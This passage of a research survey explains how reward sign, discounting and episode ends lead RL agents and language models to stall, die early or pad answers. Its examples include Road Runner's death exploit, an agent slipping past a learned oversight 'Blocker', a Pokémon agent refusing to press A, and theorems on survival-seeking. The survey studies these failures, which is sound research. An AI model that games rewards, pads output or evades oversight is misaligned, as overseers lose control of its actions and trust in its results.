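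In imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations by an expert, which may be a person or another program. A widely used method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. For each step, the classifier outputs D, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for steps that have a higher D.

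Several formulas turn D into a reward. The table gives the values of three common ones, using base-10 logarithms.

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 | always positive |
| log D | −1.00 | −0.30 | −0.05 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | either |

All three formulas give more reward for behaving like the expert, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that they are not interchangeable, because the usual software gives a reward of zero for everything after the episode ends. That zero is less than the reward for any step under the always-positive formula and more than the reward for any step under the always-negative one.

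The effect is clearest with a classifier that has learned nothing about the expert and returns D = 0.5 for every step. With γ = 0.99, the positive formula makes an episode of 10 steps worth about 2.9 and one of 1,000 steps about 30, so the agent gains by making the episode last. Under the negative formula, these values become −2.9 and −30, and the agent gains by ending the episode as soon as possible.

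A good classifier does not necessarily solve the problem. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead go from state 1 to state 2, return to state 1, and only then repeat the expert's route. They take the reward to be about 0.30 for the step from state 1 to state 2, 0.48 for the step to the goal, and close to zero for the step back, which the expert never takes. The two returns are then:

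- expert's route: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77
- route with a detour: 0.30 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.30 + 0.99³ × 0.48 ≈ 1.06

The detour earns more total reward because the step back loses almost no reward and lets the agent collect the reward for the first step twice. The classifier can give the step back a lower score as training continues, but the formula never makes that step's reward negative.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out how small the discount factor would have to be to prevent this. They assume a perfect classifier that gives R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and collect R. It can also take a wrong action for 0, then a right one for R, and continue alternating without finishing. Its return from then on is

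0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Alternating forever is worth at least R, the value of finishing, when the discount factor γ satisfies γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ is about 0.618 or more. Agents normally train with discount factors close to 1. At 0.99, alternating forever is worth nearly 50 times as much as finishing.

### What the agents did

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the untrained classifier on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. They fixed D at 0.5 and used the positive formula, so the agent received the same reward at every step and saw no demonstrations. It still scored about 1,000 points per episode on Hopper's own scoring, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed an agent trained by behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. Staying upright is a large part of the task, so an agent rewarded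 only for continuing can appear to have learned to imitate the expert.

The same formula failed on two tasks that reward finishing quickly. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible. In the other, it had to push one block next to another. People had provided 600 demonstrations using a virtual reality headset and controller, but the agent with the positive reward completely failed to learn from them.

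Jena and colleagues compared the formulas on five small grid puzzles. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or the time cap. The other three puzzles can also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is already open. In DistShift, the episode ends if the agent touches lava.

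They trained each version three times and recorded 20 test episodes per run. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent succeeded. "Fixed" means the classifier stayed at 0.5. The row for a learned value after the end refers to a remedy that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
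| Positive, trained | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, fixed | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Negative, trained | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Either sign, trained | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |
| Learned value after the end | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |

With the positive formula, the agents almost never solved a puzzle, and their episodes ran to the time cap. The fixed negative reward gave the agents no information about the puzzles either, but agents trained with it solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. Jena and colleagues say that in GoToDoor the agent with this reward went to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. Their text gives this agent a success rate of 25%, but their table of results gives 38%.

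Training the classifier made the agents much less likely to take the wrong exit. With a trained negative reward, they succeeded in at least 83% of episodes on every puzzle. The bias towards ending early was therefore much easier to overcome in these tasks than the bias towards carrying on.

### The same task with the sign reversed

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes the pair of tasks that comes closest to a controlled experiment. In each task, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode reaches its cap of ten steps, or move to a third state and end it early. The tasks differ only in their rewards, which are always +1 in one, so that staying is best, and always −1 in the other, so that leaving is best.

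Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, running each 15 times on each task with demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert when every reward was +1, but did worse than random play when every reward was −1. The third did the reverse. They conclude that the first two implementations produced rewards with a positive bias and the third a negative one.

All three implementations follow the same published method, and nothing in the task favoured one over another. Whether an agent stayed or left depended on details of the code that calculated its reward. Two of the agents prolonged the episode even when the demonstrations showed the expert leaving, but the third left when the expert stayed, so the agents did not share a preference for survival.

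Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between pieces of play. Every comparison was a tie because the pieces were all the same length and every step had the same true reward. The learned reward therefore kept its random starting values throughout training, and whether the agent stayed or left depended on chance. Some runs matched the expert, while others did no better than random play.

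### Giving the end a value

If the trouble comes from scoring everything after the end as zero, one remedy is to learn a score for it. Kostrikov and colleagues add an imaginary state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The classifier judges this state in the same way as any other. The return from the last real step becomes

r(last step) + γr(end) + γ²r(end) + … = r(last step) + γr(end)/(1 − γ)

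where r(end) is the learned reward for each step spent in the imaginary state. At γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 times r(end), so even a small reward there can decide whether the agent finishes.

With the uninformed classifier, the bias now disappears. Every step is worth 0.30 before and after the episode ends, so episodes of 10 and 1,000 steps both have a return of about 30. With a trained classifier, the value of ending depends on what the expert does. If the expert's demonstrations end at the goal, they include the imaginary state, so the classifier can learn to reward reaching it. If falling over ends the episode and the expert rarely falls, the classifier will instead associate the imaginary state with the agent's own failures.

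In the robot arm tests, the agent with this correction quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating the sum directly with the formula on the right, but training was much less stable.

The correction has practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that it turns a finite task into an endless one and requires extra software around the environment. Jena and colleagues add that researchers cannot always change the environment, particularly outside a simulation.

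The method can also fail when a task has several endings, because all of them lead to the same imaginary state. An agent that opens a blue door may then collect much the same reward afterwards as one that opens the red door. In Jena and colleagues' tests, the method succeeded in only 26% of GoToDoor episodes, about the same as opening a door at random. However, they used their own version of the method, with a different learning algorithm from the original.

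Jena and colleagues prefer the formula whose rewards can be positive or negative. With a perfect classifier, it gives R for each expert action and −R for any other. Alternating between wrong and right actions one step before the goal is then worth −R + γR − γ²R + …, or −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than the R available for finishing. This formula had the best results on their five puzzles, but all of them reward finishing a task. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training, the classifier easily recognises a clumsy agent, so most of the agent's rewards are negative and it may learn to end episodes quickly. This would be a particular problem in a task like Hopper, where the agent has to keep going.

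### A proof for an idealised agent

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always chooses the action with the highest expected return. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. For such an agent, death is equivalent to receiving a reward of zero forever.

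They show that if no reward is negative, the agent will avoid any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided another action offers a return above zero. If every reward is negative, the agent will choose death whenever it can.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent receives 0.6 per step for as long as it lives and γ is 0.9. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 while dying is still worth 0. In a game that never ended, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 10, so the agent's behaviour would not change.

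Martin and colleagues caution that real agents may behave differently from their idealised ones. Their theorems also apply only when nothing follows death. In Skiing, every reward is negative, but finishing brings a large penalty, and discounting can make it worth postponing. Whether an agent stalls therefore depends on the reward at the end and how soon it comes, as well as on the sign of the per-step reward.

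### Road Runner's profitable deaths

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that a coyote chases along a desert road. *OCAtari* (2023) explains that the player begins with three lives and scores by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote. The player loses a life if the coyote catches the bird or if the bird runs into a hazard such as a truck or a land mine.

*Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent that kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. The original paper, *Trial without Error* by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), gives a different reason. If the agent dies at the right moment, it has to repeat part of level 1, where it earns more points than it would on level 2. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so a partly trained agent scores little there. Saunders and colleagues call this the Score Exploit and credit earlier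 researchers with observing it.

An agent can score more by using up lives to repeat the end of level 1 than by going straight to level 2. Suppose level 1 is worth 5,000 points, repeating its last part is worth 1,000, and the agent earns 300 points on level 2 before it loses a life. If it enters level 2 with all three lives, it finishes with 5,900 points. If it uses two lives to repeat the end of level 1 and enters level 2 with the last one, it finishes with 7,300. An agent that could earn 1,500 points per life on level 2 would do better to go straight there, but an agent that keeps dying on level 1 gets little practice at level 2.

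The agent is rewarded for points, and dying lets it replay a section and earn points there again. As in Q\*bert, this works only if the agent can keep collecting reward after losing a life. If the learning algorithm treated each death as the end of the episode, an agent that died on level 1 would lose all later reward, including the reward from replaying the section.

### Blocking the deaths

Saunders and colleagues used Road Runner to test whether human oversight could prevent an agent from taking forbidden actions, even during training. They counted any death on level 1 as a catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced each action that was about to cause such a death with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and used it in place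 of the person while the agent's training continued.

An early version of the Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker still prevented the usual exploit, but the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to prevent this because the position was unlike the examples in its training data.

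Comparing deaths with reward helped the researchers distinguish the exploit from ordinary failure. Deaths had risen briefly several times earlier in training, but the agent's reward fell each time. Once the agent learned the new exploit, it died often and scored well.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The agent's death rate fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000. Without any oversight, the agent died about once every 200 frames, so the improved Blocker cut the rate by a factor of about 50.

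Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent that received a large penalty for dying on level 1 but was not prevented from dying. They set the penalty well above the maximum reward available in an episode, so that dying could never be worthwhile. The agent's death rate still did not appear to be approaching zero. In Pong, where they investigated a similar failure, the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden action was and had to try it again to relearn. An agent may therefore keep dying even when the penalty outweighs any possible gain, so not every avoidable death is a response to an incentive.

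### Two attitudes to death in Bubble Bobble

In Bubble Bobble, Murphy's search program also used up its early lives as a quick way to return its character to the starting corner, where the character reappears after losing a life. Some of the values the program was designed to raise were presumably higher in that corner, and dying raised them sooner than walking back would have.

On its last life, the program instead paused the game when monsters threatened the character. Its objective was the same on every life. The program hurried towards early deaths because they put the character back in the corner with the game still running, but it put off the last death because that would have ended the game.

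## Recent game agents and language models trained by reinforcement learning

The programmer Peter Whidden used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player leads a team of creatures. Losing a battle doesn't end the game. When the last creature faints, the player returns to the last Pokémon Center visited, where the team can heal. But Whidden had added a penalty for losing, so the agent stalled when its last creature fainted.

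### The Pokémon agent that would not press A

Whidden presented the project in a video in October 2023. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, each training session covered two hours of game time, and 40 sessions ran at once. The agent received reward for seeing something new on the screen and for the total level of its team.

Mein-MMO's *Artificial intelligence should solve the problems of humanity* reports that Whidden's Pokémon agent entered every battle, whether or not it could win, so Whidden penalized it for losing. Right after its first defeat, the agent stopped pressing the A button once its last Pokémon had fainted. This kept the game on the battle screen, so the agent kept its points.

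Whidden's agent is closer to the pause game than Murphy's Tetris program is, because Whidden's agent was in training and lost points when it was defeated. The popular version of the Tetris story, in which a program learns to avoid defeat by pausing, fits Whidden's agent better than Murphy's.

Unlike the player in the pause game, this agent could keep collecting reward after a loss. Staying on the battle screen is worth 0, and pressing A is worth F − P, where P is the penalty and F is the discounted reward the agent expects afterwards. Suppose it would earn 0.01 per step with γ = 0.99, so that F is 1 if play continues indefinitely. The agent should then press A if the penalty is 0.5 but not if it is 2. If only 20 steps remain in the session, F is about 0.18, so an agent that could tell how little time was left should stall even with a penalty of 0.5.

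Whidden could have removed the incentive to stall by applying the penalty as soon as the last Pokémon fainted. Pressing A would then bring no further penalty, and the agent would have to press it to earn more reward.

The evidence for this case is thin. Mein-MMO's article is a machine translation of a second-hand account, and its listed source, GamesRadar, doesn't mention the stall. A viewer's comment on a copy of the page for the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does mention the AI refusing to press A when it lost, so the video presumably shows this. None of these accounts includes how often it happened, how Whidden scored a session that ran out of time on the battle screen, or what fixed the problem.

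Random button presses would not produce a long stall. An agent that chooses evenly among seven buttons goes 100 steps without pressing A about once in five million attempts. An agent that had come to favour another button could get stuck by accident, but this agent also avoided other things that had reduced its reward. After it stored some of its creatures in a Pokémon Center's computer, which lowered its team's total level, it stayed away from Pokémon Centers until Whidden changed the rewards again.

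### Agents that lose and play on

Whidden later co-wrote a more systematic study. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) gave agents +2 for each completed event, such as an important battle, and +0.005 for each new place they reached, with further rewards for healing and gaining levels. Losing a battle carried no penalty. An episode ended only when the agent used up its step budget, which started at 10,240 and grew by 2,048 with each completed event.

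Under these rules, freezing a lost battle gains an agent nothing and wastes steps that could earn reward. The agents apparently didn't freeze battles. The standard agent's team fainted about nine times per episode, compared with about twice for skilled human players, and an agent that froze at its first defeat would have recorded at most one loss. Pleines and colleagues did not review the episodes by hand, though, so they could have missed an occasional stall.

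Some of their agents did prolong battles, but they did so to collect healing rewards. The reward was 2.5 times the fraction of health a Pokémon regained, so restoring a tenth of its health earned 0.25, as much as reaching 50 new places. Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats, which heal themselves by draining health. Bulbasaur has a similar move, so both could keep healing almost endlessly. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, against 13 for the standard agent, and never reached the next city. Without the healing reward, agents with Bulbasaur reached it in 26% of episodes.

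*Results and Concluding Thoughts* describes a later reinforcement learning agent that finishes Pokémon Red with some scripted help. That agent must be able to get past any battles it loses.

### Idling without a defeat to avoid

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) measured how often an agent idles in Pokémon Red. They trained agents on three short tasks: leaving the player's house, walking to a patch of tall grass, and winning the first battle against a rival. Before they added penalties for repetitive behaviour, 28.4% of the agent's actions were to do nothing and 32.1% were to press A. Choosing evenly among its nine actions would have given each 11%, so the agent had learned to idle, or at least had drifted into it.

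They also counted episodes in which the agent visited one position more than 10 times or triggered a detector for repeated actions more than 20 times. Such loops occurred in 41.2% of 1,000 episodes before they added penalties for looping and in 4.7% of 1,000 afterwards. The share of actions that did nothing fell to 7.5% after they separately penalized repeated button presses and removed the Start and Select buttons.

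These rates don't measure attempts to avoid defeat. The player can't lose the first two tasks, and the agents had another reason to loop because moving earned them small rewards. At the published rate of 0.2 points per tile, pacing back and forth for 100 steps earns as much as reaching the tall grass, 20 points, before any penalties.

Large penalties made the total reward highly negative and training unstable, so Mudireddy and Patibandla settled on values between 0.02 and 0.2. They also removed the Start button because the agent kept opening menus and in one case learned to save the game. Pleines and colleagues kept the button because the player needs the menu later.

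Long battles are also ambiguous evidence of stalling. *Reward Shaping* (2026), a developer's account of a personal project, reports that as the developer revised the reward, fights shortened from more than 40 turns to between four and eight, and the agent's win rate rose from about 5% to between 70% and 85%. An agent that loses after 40 turns could be stalling, but it could also be choosing weak moves.

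### Ways out of a text game

A language model that plays a game by writing its moves as text can stall in ways that a joystick agent can't. It can repeat a harmless move until the game reaches a turn limit, or write a move that the rules don't allow.

Whether this helps the model depends on the scoring, as with the time cap in the pause game and the forfeits in Tennis. A model that is likely to lose does better by running out the turns if an unfinished game counts as a draw, and by making an illegal move if the penalty is smaller than its expected loss from playing on. If the software rejects an illegal move and prompts for a new move without counting a turn, the model can keep the game from advancing by repeating illegal moves.

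In self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, the average result would not show whether the losing side stalls. If one side's gain is the other's loss, the two results add up to zero either way. An experimenter would have to count the illegal moves and the games that reached the limit.

The experiments below used mathematics questions and everyday computer tasks, so the models had no opponent to stall against. But they show how training treats a long failure compared with a short one.

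### Spreading a penalty over a longer answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and a whole answer is an episode. In a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers are right and four are wrong, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets a training signal of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1.

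Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing this signal by the length of the answer penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token over 100 tokens, but 0.001 over 1,000. For right answers, each token is rewarded more when the answer is shorter. A model trained this way can drift towards long answers when it is wrong.

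This dilutes the penalty but doesn't postpone it. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so the model can't improve its score by writing more. The fault lies in how the algorithm turns scores into adjustments to the model. In the pause game, by contrast, pausing is the better policy for a weak player.

The remedy is to divide by a number that doesn't depend on each answer's length. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens that the model generated for an update. If the update contained only the two wrong answers above, every token would get the same penalty of 1/1,100, or about 0.0009.

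Longer answers alone do not indicate this bias. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained two models with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models' answers grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. An answer over the limit could count against the model even without a special penalty, because the algorithm compared it with answers that had earned a reward. The share of answers over the limit eventually levelled off.

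In another experiment by Yeo and colleagues, the model's answers became shorter and then longer again, but never longer than before training. They suspected that the model was merely returning to its original style, because a separate part of the training kept it close to the original model.

### Padding a wrong answer

Yeo and colleagues designed a reward to control answer length. Short correct answers earned more than long correct ones, and short wrong answers lost more than long wrong ones. The second rule was meant to make the model generate longer reasoning on questions it was likely to get wrong. An answer that reached the length limit received a separate penalty.

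In a hypothetical version, a wrong answer loses 1 point if it is very short, 0.5 points at half the maximum length and almost nothing just before the limit. A model that can't solve the problem then scores best by writing until just before the limit. Here a longer wrong answer improves the score, whereas dividing by length only weakens the adjustment.

The reward made training more stable and improved results. With enough training, however, the model began to stall for a higher reward, lengthening its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also less often used the word "alternatively", which the researchers counted as a sign of trying another approach.

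Yeo and colleagues reduced the padding with a penalty for repeated phrases. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole answer. A model trained with the penalty wrote shorter answers and did better on tests than one trained on the same reward without it. The pressure to pad was strongest when the model got few answers right, and it then needed a larger penalty.

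They also found that answers became longer when the reward for a correct answer was low relative to the penalty for a wrong one, which they interpret as a kind of risk aversion. When the reward and penalty are equal, as in Tennis, answering has a positive expected reward once the model is more than 50% sure. If a right answer gains only 0.25 and a wrong one loses 1, the model has to be more than 80% sure. But further thinking may make the model more likely to be right, whereas holding the ball doesn't improve a Tennis player's skill.

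### Discounting makes agents hurry

Language models can also act as agents, carrying out a task over many turns by using software tools and reading the results. Ma and colleagues studied such agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which a task might be to move one alarm and switch off the others. An attempt ends when the model signals that it has finished or has taken 50 turns. The reward is 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't, so running out of turns without completing the task earns the same reward as any other failure.

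Ma and colleagues' method also checks the agent's progress after each turn. The agent gets a small reward whenever it meets one of the task's requirements and loses the same amount if it undoes one. They trained three sizes of model with discounting (γ = 0.95) and without it (γ = 1).

With discounting, the smallest model took 9% fewer turns on average than the same model trained with GRPO, and the middle-sized one took 20% fewer. Without discounting, the models took about as many turns as with GRPO. The agents trained with discounting also completed fewer tasks. The success rate fell from 71.5% to 68.5% for the smallest model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the middle one and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the largest, averaged over three training runs each. The table gives the results for the middle-sized model by difficulty.

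| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues explain the shorter attempts with a formula. Let D be the discounted value of all the rewards still to come. If the agent inserts a turn that changes nothing, every later reward arrives one turn later, and the return changes by

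−(1 − γ)D

At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that is ten turns away is worth 0.599 now. Adding a turn lowers that to 0.569, whether the agent uses the turn to check its work or wastes it. This may be why the agents also dropped turns they needed. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest one received the most credit per turn in more than 90% of cases with discounting, and in at most 15.5% for the same attempts without it.

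Pleines and colleagues saw a similar effect in Pokémon. When their agent could choose its first creature, it consistently picked Charmander, which took one fewer step to reach than Squirtle and two fewer than Bulbasaur. Squirtle would have been much better in the first major battle, but that battle was more than 3,000 steps away. With their discount factor of 0.997, a reward at that distance keeps only about 0.01% of its value.

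### When the outcome ahead is a loss

The formula changes sign when D is negative. If the agent expects a penalty of 1 ten turns ahead, its return is −0.599, and an extra turn raises it to −0.569. The discounting that made these agents hurry towards success would then reward them for delaying failure. Skiing creates the same incentive to delay, but it also has a penalty for each step.

That is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result. In AppWorld, a failed attempt scores 0, and when no further progress is possible D is also 0, so extra turns don't change the return. The algorithm gives failed attempts a negative signal by comparing them with successful ones, but it compares them after discounting, so failing later doesn't weaken that signal.

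To test the deduction, a researcher could train one model with γ = 0.95 and another with γ = 1, start both in lost positions of a text game where defeat scores −1, and compare how many turns each takes before losing. The game would need a turn limit, and reaching it would also have to score −1 so that neither model could avoid the penalty by stalling.

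## What the cases share and how often agents stall

Different kinds of programs have delayed the end of a game and gained different things by doing so. The table compares the main cases and includes a few in which a program ended a game or a life early. "Runs" means independent runs or repetitions, and "RL" means reinforcement learning.

| Case | Program | Effect on the clock | Gain | Runs reported | Remedy |
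|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Search | Stopped by pausing | Counters probably kept rising | 1 | Cut Start from the recording |
| Bubble Bobble | Search | Paused for about 1,000 frames | Time to find an escape | 1 | Same as Tetris |
| Ice hockey | Search | Unclear | A draw | 1 | None reported |
| Chess | Search | Loss postponed by a few moves | Loss fell outside the search | Many positions | Deeper search |
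| Tennis | RL | Stopped by not serving | No points lost | 30 per early SARSA agent, 1 for Rainbow | Penalty for holding the ball |
| Pitfall | RL | None, the agent stood still | No points lost | 1 for Rainbow | Learning from human play |
| Skiing | RL | Longer runs, in theory | Smaller discounted penalty | 3 per agent | Larger discount factor |
| Pokémon Red | RL | Stopped by not pressing A | No penalty for defeat | Unknown | No such penalty in later work |
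| Grid puzzles | RL with imitation | Ran to the time cap | Reward at every step | 3 per puzzle | Rewards that can be negative |
| Go | RL with self-play | Endless passing | Unknown | Unknown | Passing forbidden |
| *Rise of Atlantis* | Evolution | Match crashed | Survival into the next generation | 1 population | Bug repaired |
| Five-in-a-row | Evolution | Match ended at once | Win by forfeit | Unknown | None reported |
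| Road Runner | RL | Early death, level replayed | More points | 1 agent described | Deaths blocked |

The most quoted cases have the least evidence. Murphy reported one Tetris run, and there is no published count for the Go program or the Pokémon agent. Tennis is the best-measured case, because Bellemare and colleagues trained each of their five agents 30 times. The remedy in chess and Skiing was to make the program take more of the future into account, while in most of the other cases it was to change the rewards or the available actions.

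### Four conditions

The programs that stalled could delay the end of the game, and delaying scored better than they could expect from playing on. They found the delaying action through exploration or search, and no cap or penalty cancelled the gain. Cases that lack one of these conditions show how much each matters.

Double Dunk has no reliable way to stall, because a stray button press apparently ends the delay. The SARSA agents, which never stopped making random moves, lost points there, while Rainbow, which can gradually stop exploring, scored 0.

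Pokémon Red comes close to a test of whether agents stall only when delay improves their reward. Whidden's first agent stalled when a defeat carried a penalty, and the later agents, which had no such penalty, apparently did not stall in lost battles. The two projects also differed in other ways, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

DQN apparently never discovered stalling in Tennis, although it would have benefited from it. Whether an agent will discover stalling is hard to check in advance, and the explanation is somewhat circular, since the only evidence that DQN never discovered it is that DQN didn't stall. A proper test would record how often an agent holds the ball during training and what value it learns to assign to doing so.

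Time caps seldom cancel the gain from stalling. In Tennis, a stalled game still ended with a score of 0 under a time cap. A penalty for holding the ball should work better, but nobody has trained the same agent on Tennis with and without it.

Caps and penalties reduce the benefit of delay, so strictly speaking they fall under the condition that delay must benefit the agent. They deserve separate attention because discounting can make a distant penalty ineffective.

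### A list of successes

Most people know these cases from *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began in April 2018 with 30 examples merged from earlier collections. Anyone can submit an example through a web form, and Krakovna decides whether it is specification gaming or only a surprising result. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in April 2020, and a copy stored in April 2024 has 62. The list hardly grew in those four years, which probably reflects how many people submitted examples more than how often agents misbehaved.

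By a generous count, 11 of the 62 entries concern how a game, a level or a life ends. Nine are familiar: the Tetris pause, the passing in Go, the missing hockey player, the two kinds of crashed match, the high-flying pancake, and the deaths in Road Runner, Bubble Bobble and Q\*bert. In the tenth, an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge found a sequence of actions that let it stay in the treasure room forever, collecting points, instead of moving to the next level. In the eleventh, digital organisms avoided deletion by playing dead.

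Only four of the 11 descriptions mention a program that was losing or might lose. Two are about Murphy's search program, one is about the evolved players that crashed *Rise of Atlantis*, and one is about Road Runner, where the original paper gives a different reason for the deaths. The list therefore has no well-supported example of a reinforcement learning agent that stalled to avoid losing. Tennis is the case with by far the most runs, but it isn't on the list, perhaps because a score of 0 in a results table is less entertaining than a paused game.

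Each entry in the list has a description, its authors and its source, but there is no column for the number of runs or for attempts in which nothing odd happened, so the list can't show how often agents stall. If stalls occurred in 10 of 100 training runs at one laboratory and in 10 of 10,000 at another, and each submitted its two funniest, both would contribute two entries even though stalling was 100 times as common at the first.

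### Counting games and algorithms

Bellemare and colleagues drew 50 Atari games at random, and in three of them, or 6%, avoiding play beat every trained agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The trained agents themselves avoided play only in Tennis. The count of three misses any game in which stalling helps only when the agent is about to lose, as it did in Tetris.

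The rate is much higher within Tennis, where eight of the nine trained agents compared earlier finished close to 0. DQN was the exception. Six of the eight were versions of SARSA, though, so they are not independent evidence. In Pitfall, two of four algorithms finished on 0. Stalling from the start helps in few games, but where it does and the agent can keep it up, most of the algorithms tested have learned to do it.

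These figures describe Atari agents from 2012 to 2019, and it is unclear how well they apply to newer systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the AI risk research institute MIRI, reports mixed results on whether more capable models exploit their objectives more often, although their exploits have become more sophisticated.

### What theorems prove about end states

Other research considers goals in general instead of particular games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that many kinds of agent are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with a wide range of final goals. Staying in operation is a common example, because an agent that has stopped can do nothing more for its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of Bostrom's idea for a simple mathematical model.

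The model is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, in which each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another. In a terminal state, such as a "game over" screen, every action leads back to the same state. The main result about terminal states concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Only where the agent finally settles affects that average, because the reward it collects on the way becomes negligible.

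In an invented example, an agent can settle in "game over" or in one of three other states that it can reach only by staying alive. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the best policy is to settle in the one worth 4. "Game over" is worth 4 in six of the 24 possible orders, so staying alive is best in the other 18.

The proof works by swapping rewards. When "game over" is best in an assignment, swapping its reward with that of A, B or C produces an assignment in which staying alive is best. So whatever the initial rewards, staying alive is best in at least as many assignments as dying is.

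Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its score. The player dies by going left, but by going elsewhere can reach thousands of states where it could remain. For most ways of assigning reward, the best policy therefore avoids going left, even though few of them resemble the real score.

Stalling fits this result less well than dying does, because an agent can also settle in a paused game. Turner and colleagues show that the best policies tend not to settle in any particular state, and give the example of a robot idling at the centre of a room. If a Tetris game one piece from defeat could end in only one paused screen or one "game over" screen, each screen would be the better choice in half of the reward assignments. If the program could pause with the last piece at any of 15 heights, there would be 15 paused screens, and pausing would be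 best in 15 of every 16 assignments.

Averaging reward over unlimited time also removes the incentive to stall in several of the cases in the table. Whidden's agent, for example, stalled to avoid the penalty for losing a Pokémon battle, but that penalty comes only once, and a single penalty has no effect on an average over unlimited time.

Another difficulty is that "most" refers to all possible assignments of reward, while designers choose theirs for a purpose. Suppose a designer wants the game to end quickly and so gives −1 to A, B and C and 0 to "game over". The best policy is then to end the game. Moving the 0 to A, B or C would make staying alive best, so three of the four arrangements favour survival, but the designer chose the fourth. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to write good reward functions, but think it may be hard to write ones without such harmful incentives.

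### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem covers only optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with the weaker requirement that, roughly, changing an agent's objective can redirect its choices. They found that many ways of making decisions, including some partly random ones, meet this requirement, and they applied the result to policies learned in Montezuma's Revenge.

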